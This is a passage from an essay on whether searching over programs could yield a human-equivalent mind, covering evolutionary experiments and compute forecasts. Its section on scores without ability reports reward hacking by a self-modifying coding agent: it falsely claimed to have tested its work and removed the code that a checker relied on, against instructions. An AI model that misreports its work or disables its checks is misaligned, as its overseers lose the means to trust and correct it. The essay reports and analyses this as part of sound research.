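For people whose data the team had kept out of training, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made (a score of 0.44). The original Llama assigned 56% (0.58), and specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments assigned 57% (0.56). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, although they were at some disadvantage because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

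Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from its training data. One changed the spaceships in a story to magic carpets, one offered three options instead of two, and one tested logical reasoning, which the team had excluded from training.

But predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds these rates swap. Suppose a person chooses the first machine 55 times, notices the change and chooses the second 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions, but if it plays the game, it never switches machines.

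When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but adapted more normally. So training had improved Centaur's predictions but made its behaviour worse, at least on this task. The comparison is less direct because it used data from a standard mathematical model of learning instead of real participants. The team did compare Centaur with people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, and Centaur made many more errors.

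Binz and colleagues had run their own tests in which Centaur's answers fed back into its input, which they describe as a much stronger test than prediction. In a slot-machine task where people balance trying new options against using familiar ones, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same kind of task and found that its choices did not change with the number of rounds left in the way people's did, so a model can evidently score about as well as people while behaving quite differently.

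Other critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a study by Liu and Ding that suggests Centaur was very good at memorising patterns. They removed or altered the instructions in four tasks, and Centaur's predictions were sometimes still better than those of the specialised models. But its predictions were best when the text was intact, and the critique doesn't explain its success on unfamiliar experiments.

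Olivia Guest, one of van Rooij's co-authors, raises a more basic objection. She calls prediction "a red herring" because Centaur was not built on a theory of how people think (Zimmer 2025, *The New York Times*). Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument and test it in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They gave other language models a description of a standard decision task, without training them on people's choices in it, and some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Many different mechanisms can produce the same choices, so a good fit doesn't show that a model uses the same mechanism as people.

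As with the comparison to tide tables, this is a problem for psychologists but not for a search. The same is true of some of Centaur's oddities. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times are very different from a person's. ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software. It Is Alive!* (2025), a blog post that draws on an article in *Science*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, compared with about seven for people. Such recall is a serious fault in a model of human memory but an advantage in a program that only has to be as capable as a person.

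Namazova's objection matters more for a search, because a human-equivalent program has to act, and a good predictor may act badly. Imperfect simulated people can still be useful. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur to simulate 25 participants in each of fifty experiments. After a test on ten experiments with real participants, it reports that theories based on the simulated data can generalise to humans. Those experiments all involved choosing between pairs of options, so they cover only a small part of what a mind does.

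### Succeeding in a world

A search could also score programs by what they achieve, as Dobrev proposed. The computer then has to run the candidate and its world together. At each step it works out what the candidate's action changes and what the candidate can observe next. In Go, this means little more than updating a board, but for an animal it means simulating ground, weather, food and other animals with brains of their own.

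Sempere objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that the evolution anchor leaves this work out. The anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems, but calculating what a neuron will do requires knowing what signals reach it, and many of those signals come from the animal's surroundings.

The extra computation could be almost any amount. Sempere estimates that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is tiny compared with the anchor. At the other extreme, he mentions a weather-forecasting supercomputer that can do 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and models only the atmosphere, at a far coarser scale than an animal experiences. His colleague Misha Yagudin observed that an extra 10% would make no difference to such a rough estimate, but an extra factor of 10¹⁰ would make it badly wrong.

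The answer depends roughly on how much computation the smallest animals' surroundings need. The anchor assumes that all the nervous systems alive at a typical time perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Adding 40% for the environment would hardly change the estimate, and would supply 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for every patch ten metres square, which is more than one game of Minecraft needs. This might be enough for large animals. But most of the animals in the estimate are tiny worms, about 10²¹ of them, and if the same computation were divided among them, each would get only 4,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings. Giving every worm its own game of Minecraft would take 50 million times as much computation as all the nervous systems.

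Cotra replies that a search may not need a realistic world. She thinks some highly abstract mathematical environments could take little computation to run and still be rich enough to support very intelligent agents, and that these would probably be sufficient, though she isn't confident. She also notes that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games do. For a model that learns from text, the environment takes almost no computation.

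Go partly supports this reply. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, while the rules stayed simple. But it learned only Go, and nobody has shown that an abstract world that takes little computation to simulate can produce general ability. Text covers far more subjects, but it records what people have already said and done, so a candidate can't use it to find out what would happen if it tried something new.

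Sempere's objection therefore counts mainly against using the evolution anchor as a safe upper limit. If a search has to recreate something like the conditions in which animals evolved, the limit could be too low by many orders of magnitude. The objection is much weaker against a search that learns mostly from text or simple games. Sempere recommends that most people change their forecasts only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%.

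### A higher score without the ability

Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues saw a search exploit its scoring method while they were working on the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent sometimes falsely reported testing its work. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix this by scoring agents with an automatic checker, which relied on special markers in the record of each agent's actions. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. This stopped the checker from detecting false reports without fixing the underlying problem.

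The researchers caught this because they could read a short change to the code. They would have had a much harder time if the same trick had been spread across billions of numbers in a neural network.

A stronger search is more likely to turn up false positives because it tries more candidates. Suppose one candidate in a million can pass a test without the ability it is meant to detect, and one in a trillion has the ability. A search that tries a thousand candidates will probably find neither. A search that tries a hundred million will find about a hundred false positives and probably no real success. A search that tries a trillion can expect one real success, along with about a million false positives.

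Luck has a similar effect even if no candidate cheats. A program that fails in 1% of situations has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 random tests in a row. But if a search tries a million such programs on the same tests, about 43 will pass. New tests would expose nearly all of these lucky programs, but not a program that exploits a fault in the checker, because that fault is there in every test.

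Better ways of proposing candidates can make a search more likely to exploit loopholes in its scoring. Random mutation finds a loophole only by accident, but a language model may be able to read the scoring code or guess how it works. Making the model more useful to the search also makes it better at finding loopholes.

A score can also stop tracking its goal when the checker has no fault. Oh and Linzen (2026) point out that language models now predict the next word much better than people do, so their predictions are becoming less like human ones. Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to the vast amount the models remember from training and partly to their almost perfect memory of the text they have just read. Better prediction is welcome for many uses, but somebody who wanted a model of a human reader would have had to stop improving the score at some point.

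### What behaviour can establish

A human-equivalent program only has to match what a mind can do, so behaviour is the right kind of evidence. But people can deal with far more situations than any test contains. If a program passes all 3,000 new tests picked at random from some range of tasks, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time on that range. We learn very little about tasks outside that range, such as running a project for three years. A short conversation is even weaker evidence, since Block's lookup table could pass one.

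Da Pelo and colleagues propose looking inside the program as well. Their method, the Minimal Cognitive Grid, rates an artificial system on how far its internal structure follows that of a natural mind, how general it is, and how closely its performance matches people's. Success at a task is therefore only part of the evidence. They cite Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's joke that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, and accept that no model can copy every detail.

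The grid is a stronger test of whether a program works like a human mind, but it should not be the final test for this search. Requiring a human-like structure could make the search reject a program that does everything a person can. An aeroplane, for example, would do badly on a similar grid for birds even though it can fly.

Looking inside a program can still help in a different way, because how it works is evidence about how it will behave in untested situations. For example, one program might add three-digit numbers by carrying digits from column to column, while another has memorised the answers. If both add every pair correctly, no test restricted to three-digit numbers could tell them apart, but the first will probably add ten-digit numbers correctly too and the second won't.

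The most convincing test of ability itself would be long, varied work that the search has never used for scoring, with experts judging the results. Kirgis and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind, giving AI agents six days to work on unpublished research questions, and it exposed failures of judgement that shorter tests could have missed. Such tests would take far too long to give to every candidate. El Capitan could run a thousand finalists through three simulated years each in about 1.7 years, but a million candidates would take 1,700 years.

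So a practical search would use a score that takes little compute to choose the finalists, and give only those the long exam. This works only if the score doesn't eliminate programs that learn slowly.

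## How far search has got from simple beginnings

A quick early test is safe only if programs on the way to a mind tend to score better than the programs around them. Nobody can check this for minds yet, but in many experiments a search has started from very simple programs, with few ready-made parts, and had to build everything else. These experiments are the nearest evidence on whether a series of small improvements can lead from simple programs to intelligent ones.

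### Stepping stones in Avida

In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program himself but did not score its descendants, which survived if they kept copying themselves. They soon diversified, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions symbiosis and parasitism among them. The parasites were short programs that used their neighbours' copying code. New kinds of behaviour eventually stopped appearing, and when Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs in 2003, he found no growth. Programs in Tierra gained little from any ability except copying, and shorter programs copy faster.

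Avida, a later system of the same kind, rewards programs for doing more than copying themselves. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how complex abilities evolve. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a handwritten 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. A program got extra running time if it read in 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logical operation on them.

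The hardest of the nine operations was EQU ("equals"), which gives a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of the 26 instructions does any logic, and a program for EQU has to use it at least five times, in coordination with instructions that move data. The shortest such program the researchers could write has 19 instructions. The reward for an operation doubled with each extra use of the logic instruction it required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest to 32 for EQU.

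| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million each against 12.2 million in the first row. At least 16 changes separate the original program from one that performs EQU, and in the last row no reward came before the final change. In Silva's terms, this is a large coupling width. There are nearly 8 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of 19 instructions, so random guessing had almost no chance of finding one that works, even though many do.

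None of the eight simpler operations was essential, since for each one, at least one population evolved EQU from a parent program that could not perform it. In the population that the researchers traced most closely, 45 of the 111 steps leading to EQU were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU broke a simpler operation and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that change, the program could no longer perform EQU, so a search that always discarded the worse candidate would have missed this route.

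Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding the simpler operations. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair answer for biology, but somebody designing a search for a mind has to find the intermediate stages and reward them. The simpler relatives of EQU are easy to list, but nobody has a similar list for reasoning or planning. The second row of the table suggests, however, that an incomplete list might be good enough.

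### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

Avida's programs compute fixed functions. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for programs that learn. They built these programs from 65 operations from school mathematics short of calculus, such as addition, sines, averages and multiplying matrices. They left out derivatives on purpose, so the search would have to discover any way of calculating gradients.

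Each candidate program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer to an example, and Learn changes the memory once the right answer is given. The search starts with empty programs. It repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the best of them with a random change, and discards the oldest program in the population.

In its best-known result, the search rediscovered backpropagation. The researchers generated problems with small neural networks and had the search look for a program to solve them. Given only one problem, it found a program with the answers written in, which Dobrev would call a crammer. Given many problems that needed different answers, it found a two-layer network and the code to train it, about 14 lines in total. But for this experiment the researchers allowed only the operations that such a network uses, and fixed the length of each part to match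 a known solution.

A second experiment removed those restrictions and set the task of telling two kinds of small picture apart. Of 20 searches, 13 produced an algorithm that beat a simple neural network designed by people. The best one got 84.1% of full-size pictures right, against 82.2% for that network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. The best algorithm used several techniques that people had already invented, such as averaging the network's weights during training. The search could not have discovered convolution, the technique behind much better image classifiers, because the search space could not express it.

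People still made many of the important choices. They wrote the outer program that presents labelled examples one at a time and runs Predict and Learn in turn. They limited Predict to 21 instructions and Learn to 45, with no loops or function calls. Before the final test, they analysed the evolved code by hand to find which numbers needed adjusting for larger pictures.

The second experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores, each handling 2,000 to 10,000 candidate programs per second. At that rate, it could get through roughly 10¹³ candidates in five days, including duplicates that the system recognised and weak programs that it abandoned early. It needed that many because good programs were rare. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, with the right operations and lengths provided, only about one random program in ten million did well. Evolution was about five times as efficient as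 random search on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

### Yampolskiy's verdict on evolved software

AutoML-Zero belongs to a tradition called genetic programming, which applies evolutionary search to whole programs. John Koza established the field in the 1990s, and its supporters expected it to produce more and more complicated software as computers got faster. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy reviewed the results two years before AutoML-Zero and concluded that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He called a program non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

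Yampolskiy's most striking example is a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to write a program that prints "hi" and about six million to write one that prints "I love all humans". He admits that singling out an unreviewed preprint may be unfair, though he considers it typical of the field. A literature review he quotes is stronger evidence. It found that most papers avoided programs with loops and memory, and that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

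Koza had better results, including two patentable inventions from a run of nearly 29 days on a machine with 1,000 nodes. Yampolskiy counts such successes as optimisation, because the search improved the solution to a particular problem rather than writing new software. He also thinks most of the field's progress came from using more computing power to cover more of the search space, much as one would expect from random search.

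Yampolskiy gives two explanations for the failure. One is a shortage of computing power. He quotes an estimate that the evolution of humans took about 10⁵⁰ operations, if copying DNA and making RNA and proteins count as computing. This shortage could end, and he mentions that neural networks disappointed people for decades before they had enough data and faster machines. The other explanation is that working programs are too far apart for small improvements to lead from one to the next, in which case faster machines won't help much.

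AutoML-Zero has partly answered him. Its growing advantage over random search shows that evolution was doing more than trying many programs. It is debatable whether its rediscovery of backpropagation meets his standard, because a programmer who already knew the method could write those 14 lines in well under an hour, but researchers took many years to invent it.

AlphaEvolve has since produced more substantial code, and DeepMind's search found a strong learning rule, but both had more human help. Yampolskiy's verdict is therefore out of date for automated search in general, though it has held up fairly well for searches that start from scratch.

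### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written self-copying program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code instead. Its "soup" held 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined the strings in pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves again, without scoring any of them.

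In 40% of runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. This happened about as often without random mutation, so the researchers concluded that the replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. This would make automated search more promising if interaction between programs were an unusually powerful way to find new ones.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector in *BFF* that recognises a single replicator before it takes over. They could then compare letting programs interact with generating them at random.

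| How the programs arose | Average number tried before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Starting with the number 64 helps a program copy itself to the right place, because each string is 64 bytes long. Two simple pieces of human knowledge made random guessing about 300 times as efficient, and much better than interaction, although interaction was still necessary for replicators to spread.

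One success in 29 million is about as likely as guessing 25 bits correctly. The first replicator could arise without intermediate steps because it was short enough to find by chance, but that chance falls quickly as programs get longer. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. None appeared in billions of executions, and none appeared in a variant with a 25-byte replicator. In both languages, a handwritten replicator often took over once they added it.

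A replicator is also a long way from a program that does anything useful. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve both abilities from random code. The programs occupy a grid where each niche has its own polynomial to calculate, and those that calculate it correctly interact more often. The system itself never copies programs, so self-copying has to evolve. Over a million rounds, self-copying and the ability to solve linear, quadratic and cubic problems regularly evolved together. Avida produced a similar result, but it started with a handwritten ancestor. People still chose which problems to reward in the newer system, and the problems were easy.

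### Whether complexity keeps growing

For billions of years, life on Earth has kept producing new, adaptive structures, with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. Researchers call this open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on the definition, which makes success hard to judge.

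*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that complexity levels off in most artificial systems. A recent example comes from *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), a short conference paper about a system in which agents survive by staying within limits on energy and resources. Without a score, useful genetic changes continued to accumulate in 7 of 12 runs, but in all seven a measure of the agents' complexity stopped rising at about the same level. Sharma then let agents alter their surroundings, as many organisms do, by releasing a chemical. After 50,000 generations, they were no more complex than agents in a control experiment where the chemical had no effect.

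Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, report an exception. In their models, patterns compete on a score from a hash function, which turns a pattern of any size into an essentially arbitrary number. A larger pattern with a higher score is nearly always possible, and in some versions the patterns keep growing. But a high score doesn't correspond to any ability, so the patterns grow without becoming more capable. Some of the growth also occurs because the simulation chooses competitors by picking cells at random, so a pattern with more cells takes part in more competitions.

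Sharma suspects that a fixed set of physical laws may cause the ceiling, and plans to let the laws evolve. Nils Barricelli, one of the first people to simulate evolution on a computer, had already treated the rules of interaction as part of the system. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts his approach with the fixed programming language in the soup experiments. Nobody has yet shown that changing the rules removes the ceiling.

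### Too little structure or too little computing

These results may mean that search stalls unless people supply most of the structure, or the experiments may have been far too small to tell. The table compares the experiments with evolution, using Baum's estimate of the number of creatures and the evolution anchor's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all nervous systems, over a billion years.

| Search | Candidates | Computation |
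|---|---|---|
| Avida, one population | 12 million programs | about 10¹⁰ instructions |
| Random-code soup, one run | about a billion pairings | at most 10¹³ steps |
| AutoML-Zero, second experiment | about 10¹³ programs | about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, at 10¹⁰ per core per second |
| Evolution | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures | about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP |

These units are not equivalent, but the gaps are so large that the difference hardly matters. Even AutoML-Zero used only about one part in 10²² of the computation in the last row, so the failure of these searches to produce a mind is almost no evidence that a larger search would fail. A plateau can also be temporary. Life consisted only of single cells for more than a billion years, and an observer during that time would have reported that its complexity had levelled off.

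But scale can't be the whole explanation. If a system has stopped improving because nothing in it rewards further improvement, running it for longer will probably achieve little. In Avida, a program that performs all nine rewarded operations has no more rewards to earn, and Tierra offered even fewer rewards.

Real and colleagues have some direct evidence of how computing power and design work together. On a simplified version of their task, they measured how often a search found an algorithm more accurate than a plain neural network.

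| Search method | 10 processes | 100 processes | 1,000 processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic evolutionary search | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With four improvements | 0% | 10% | 53% |

The improved search let separate populations exchange programs, skipped duplicates, tested on a second set of pictures and gave up early on weak candidates. A hundred times as much computing power achieved nothing without these improvements, which themselves achieved nothing at the smallest scale. None of them specified how a learning algorithm should work. So a search may need people to supply a good method and good tests, which is less demanding than knowing most of the answer in advance. However, this version allowed only the operations that a neural network needs, so people had already supplied part of the answer.

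The programs seem to have plateaued mainly because their environments gave them little more to gain. Clune expected suitable environments to be the hardest part of an AI-generating algorithm, and these experiments support him. To get from simple programs to a mind, a search would need an environment where slightly more capable programs keep doing slightly better, through many more stages than Avida's nine. The experiments show that gradual paths exist to logic operations and short learning algorithms, with at most a few dozen essential instructions, but not whether those paths continue further.

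One way to test whether size is what limits an evolving system would be to take one that has levelled off, make it a thousand times larger without changing its rules, and see whether it gets any further. Horiguchi and Sayama tried something similar by enlarging their grid. Above a certain size, the patterns could suddenly begin runaway growth, so scale can change what an evolving system does. But those patterns were competing on arbitrary numbers, and it would be more useful to run the experiment on programs that have something to learn.

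## How long the search would take

AutoML-Zero used about one part in 10²² of the computation that animal nervous systems may have done during evolution. How soon a search could do enough computation depends on whether it would need anywhere near evolution's total, and on how long people can keep adding computing power at the present rate. Published estimates of the computation needed range from about 10²⁸ FLOP to more than 10⁵¹, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the search would have to repeat.

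### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first estimated how many neurons are alive at one time. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects, each with the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans add almost nothing to this total, since before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

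The cost of simulating a neuron is much less certain, because it depends on how much detail matters. To squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life, so

speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10⁹

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and multiplying the speed by that gives the total number of operations.

| What the program simulates | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
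|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons, treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The last row matches the top of Shulman and Bostrom's printed range, 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, but the first row doesn't match the bottom. Their inputs give 10³⁴, not the printed 10³¹, which would require simulating a neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s. They don't show the multiplication, so the factor of 1,000 is hard to explain, though it may be a slip. The higher figure, 10³⁴, is safer to use.

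They compared their range with the fastest supercomputer of the time, which managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and noted that ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, reaching 10³⁴ FLOP/s would take about 120 years, and reaching 10⁴⁴ nearly 190. If a designed search needed ten orders of magnitude less computation, the 120 years would fall to 54.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

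In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which became one of the most influential AI forecasts of the following years. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs slightly from a program equivalent to a human mind, but Cotra took the human brain as evidence that transformative AI is possible.

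Ajeya Cotra's "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors" estimates when someone could afford the computation to train a transformative AI model. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so the report uses biological quantities as possible estimates. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons.

According to Epoch AI, which published a summary of her report, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such ancestors were alive at a time. She put a nematode at 10⁴ FLOP/s and the time since the first neurons at 10¹⁶ seconds. So

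10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Each input is a round number. Estimates of the nematode population run from 10²⁰ to 10²², so the total could be ten times higher or lower. She dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and using a billion years instead would raise the total to 3 × 10⁴¹.

The estimate treats the history of intelligence as a history of nematodes because, on these figures, those alive today do about 10²⁵ FLOP/s in total. That is slightly more than seven billion people would do at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and for most of the period there were no people.

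Cotra's answer is close to the bottom of the range recalculated from Shulman and Bostrom, but the agreement is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel. If a typical nematode has about 300 neurons, as *C. elegans* does, 10²¹ nematodes have about 3 × 10²³ neurons, roughly a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count. Cotra's estimate uses about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, whereas the lowest figure in the table is 1.

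The supercomputer El Capitan would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ years to do the total of 10⁴¹ operations, which is roughly 130,000 times the age of the universe.

### Much smaller anchors

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. Her other anchors suppose that people can skip most of what evolution did.

The lifetime anchor assumes that training needs roughly as much computation as a brain does while growing up. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, does 10²⁴ FLOP. That already looked too low in 2020, when it was only a few times what GPT-3 had needed. Zador argues that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, and the calculation leaves out that contribution. Cotra adjusted the figure upwards to a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

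For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed that a search would adjust about as many numbers as the human genome has bytes, around 7.5 × 10⁸, and that each candidate would have to run for years to show whether a change had helped. A simple calculation roughly reproduces her median of 10³³ FLOP. She allowed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the finished program, ten times her figure for the brain. Three years at that speed is about 10²⁴ FLOP. If the search needs about one such trial for each number it adjusts, the total is 7.5 × 10³² FLOP.

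The genome anchor is the closest to Turing's child machine. It is eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor because it assumes that people can search among genomes far more efficiently than evolution did, which nobody has shown how to do. If such a search has no gradients to follow and must rely on scores alone, it could need far more than one trial per parameter.

The remaining anchors assume a very large neural network trained by the methods of 2020. Cotra distinguished them by their "horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. For example, someone playing a slot machine sees the result in a second, but someone starting a company may wait ten years to learn whether it succeeded.

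| Anchor | What training is assumed to need | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, three versions | A brain-sized network and a horizon of seconds to years | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 65% |
| Genome | A search over short programs that each take years to judge | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems so far | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

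The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. Cotra then estimated how quickly training would become cheaper and how much people would pay for it. She got a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

The lifetime anchor is the lowest and the easiest to test. Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP several years ago without producing a human-equivalent program, so the unadjusted figure was too low for the methods people have used. The largest runs will soon approach the adjusted figure of 10²⁸ FLOP. If they pass it by a wide margin and the programs still lack important human abilities, the lifetime anchor will look much less plausible, though a better learning method could still produce a human-equivalent program with that much compute.

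### An estimate from sunlight

The energy available to evolution also puts an upper bound on how much computation it could have done. The forecaster Ege Erdil estimated this bound using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

He started from about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of energy from the sun per year. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, that is enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits. The Earth is about a hundred times as warm, which lowers the number by two orders of magnitude. He subtracted two or three more because a FLOP needs perhaps 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, four or five because real systems waste energy, and another two or three because most sunlight doesn't contribute to evolution. That left about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

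In the 2023 draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of living things. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight surely powered less computing than the average joule of food in a human body. They got an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the brain's. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses are lower, at about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷.

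Their reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't produce those numbers by itself. A body that uses 100 watts and contains a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of sunlight would give 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. To get 2 × 10⁴⁰, they must have assumed that only about one joule in two million counts. That may well be right, since plants capture only a small part of the sunlight and animals eat only some of the plants. But the answer depends more on that fraction than on the physics, so calling it an upper limit overstates its certainty.

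Ahuja and Schmidt describe converting energy into FLOP as weird and possibly flawed from the start. They also point out that training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in about two seconds, so anyone who took the comparison literally would have expected very little of GPT-4.

Their review also covers other estimates of evolution's computation. The highest assumes one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million for the rest of nature, and comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. That total includes bodies and surroundings as well as brains. For nervous systems alone, most estimates are between 10³⁷ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, unless every neuron needs a detailed simulation.

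### From operations to years

The largest training run in Epoch's published estimates, as of September 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times that. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold each year, the number of years *t* that it takes to get there satisfies

5ᵗ = 2 × 10¹⁴

which makes *t* about 20. A single run would match all of evolution in about 2046.

The estimated time depends heavily on how efficient the search is. The table applies two of Shulman and Bostrom's possible efficiency gains to the evolution anchor, under different assumptions about growth.

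| Total the search needs | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year | 5 times a year until spending hits a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (no saving) | 20 years | 26 years | 89 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP (10⁵ times as efficient) | 13 years | 17 years | 51 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP (10¹⁰ times as efficient) | 6 years | 8 years | 14 years |

The rate of 3.6 comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, which cites more recent Epoch data.

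Shulman and Bostrom's largest figure, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude, would leave only 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten seconds' work for a brain. An ordinary laptop could finish the search within a day or so. If so good a method were within easy reach, people would probably have stumbled on it already. Any saving of more than 14 orders of magnitude would also bring the search within the size of runs that companies have already carried out. This is a reason to be wary of the most optimistic figure, though it doesn't prove that such savings are impossible, because nobody has used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on an evolutionary search.

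The anchor could also be too low, either because Earth was lucky or because the search would have to simulate surroundings as well as brains. At fivefold annual growth, each extra order of magnitude adds less than a year and a half. Even the correction of 17 orders of magnitude based on Hanson's estimate of how rare civilisations are would add only 24 years. The optimistic result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that growth continues.

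### Why the growth may not last

Cotra estimated that one dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. For the largest run to grow fivefold a year, spending on it has to grow nearly fourfold a year.

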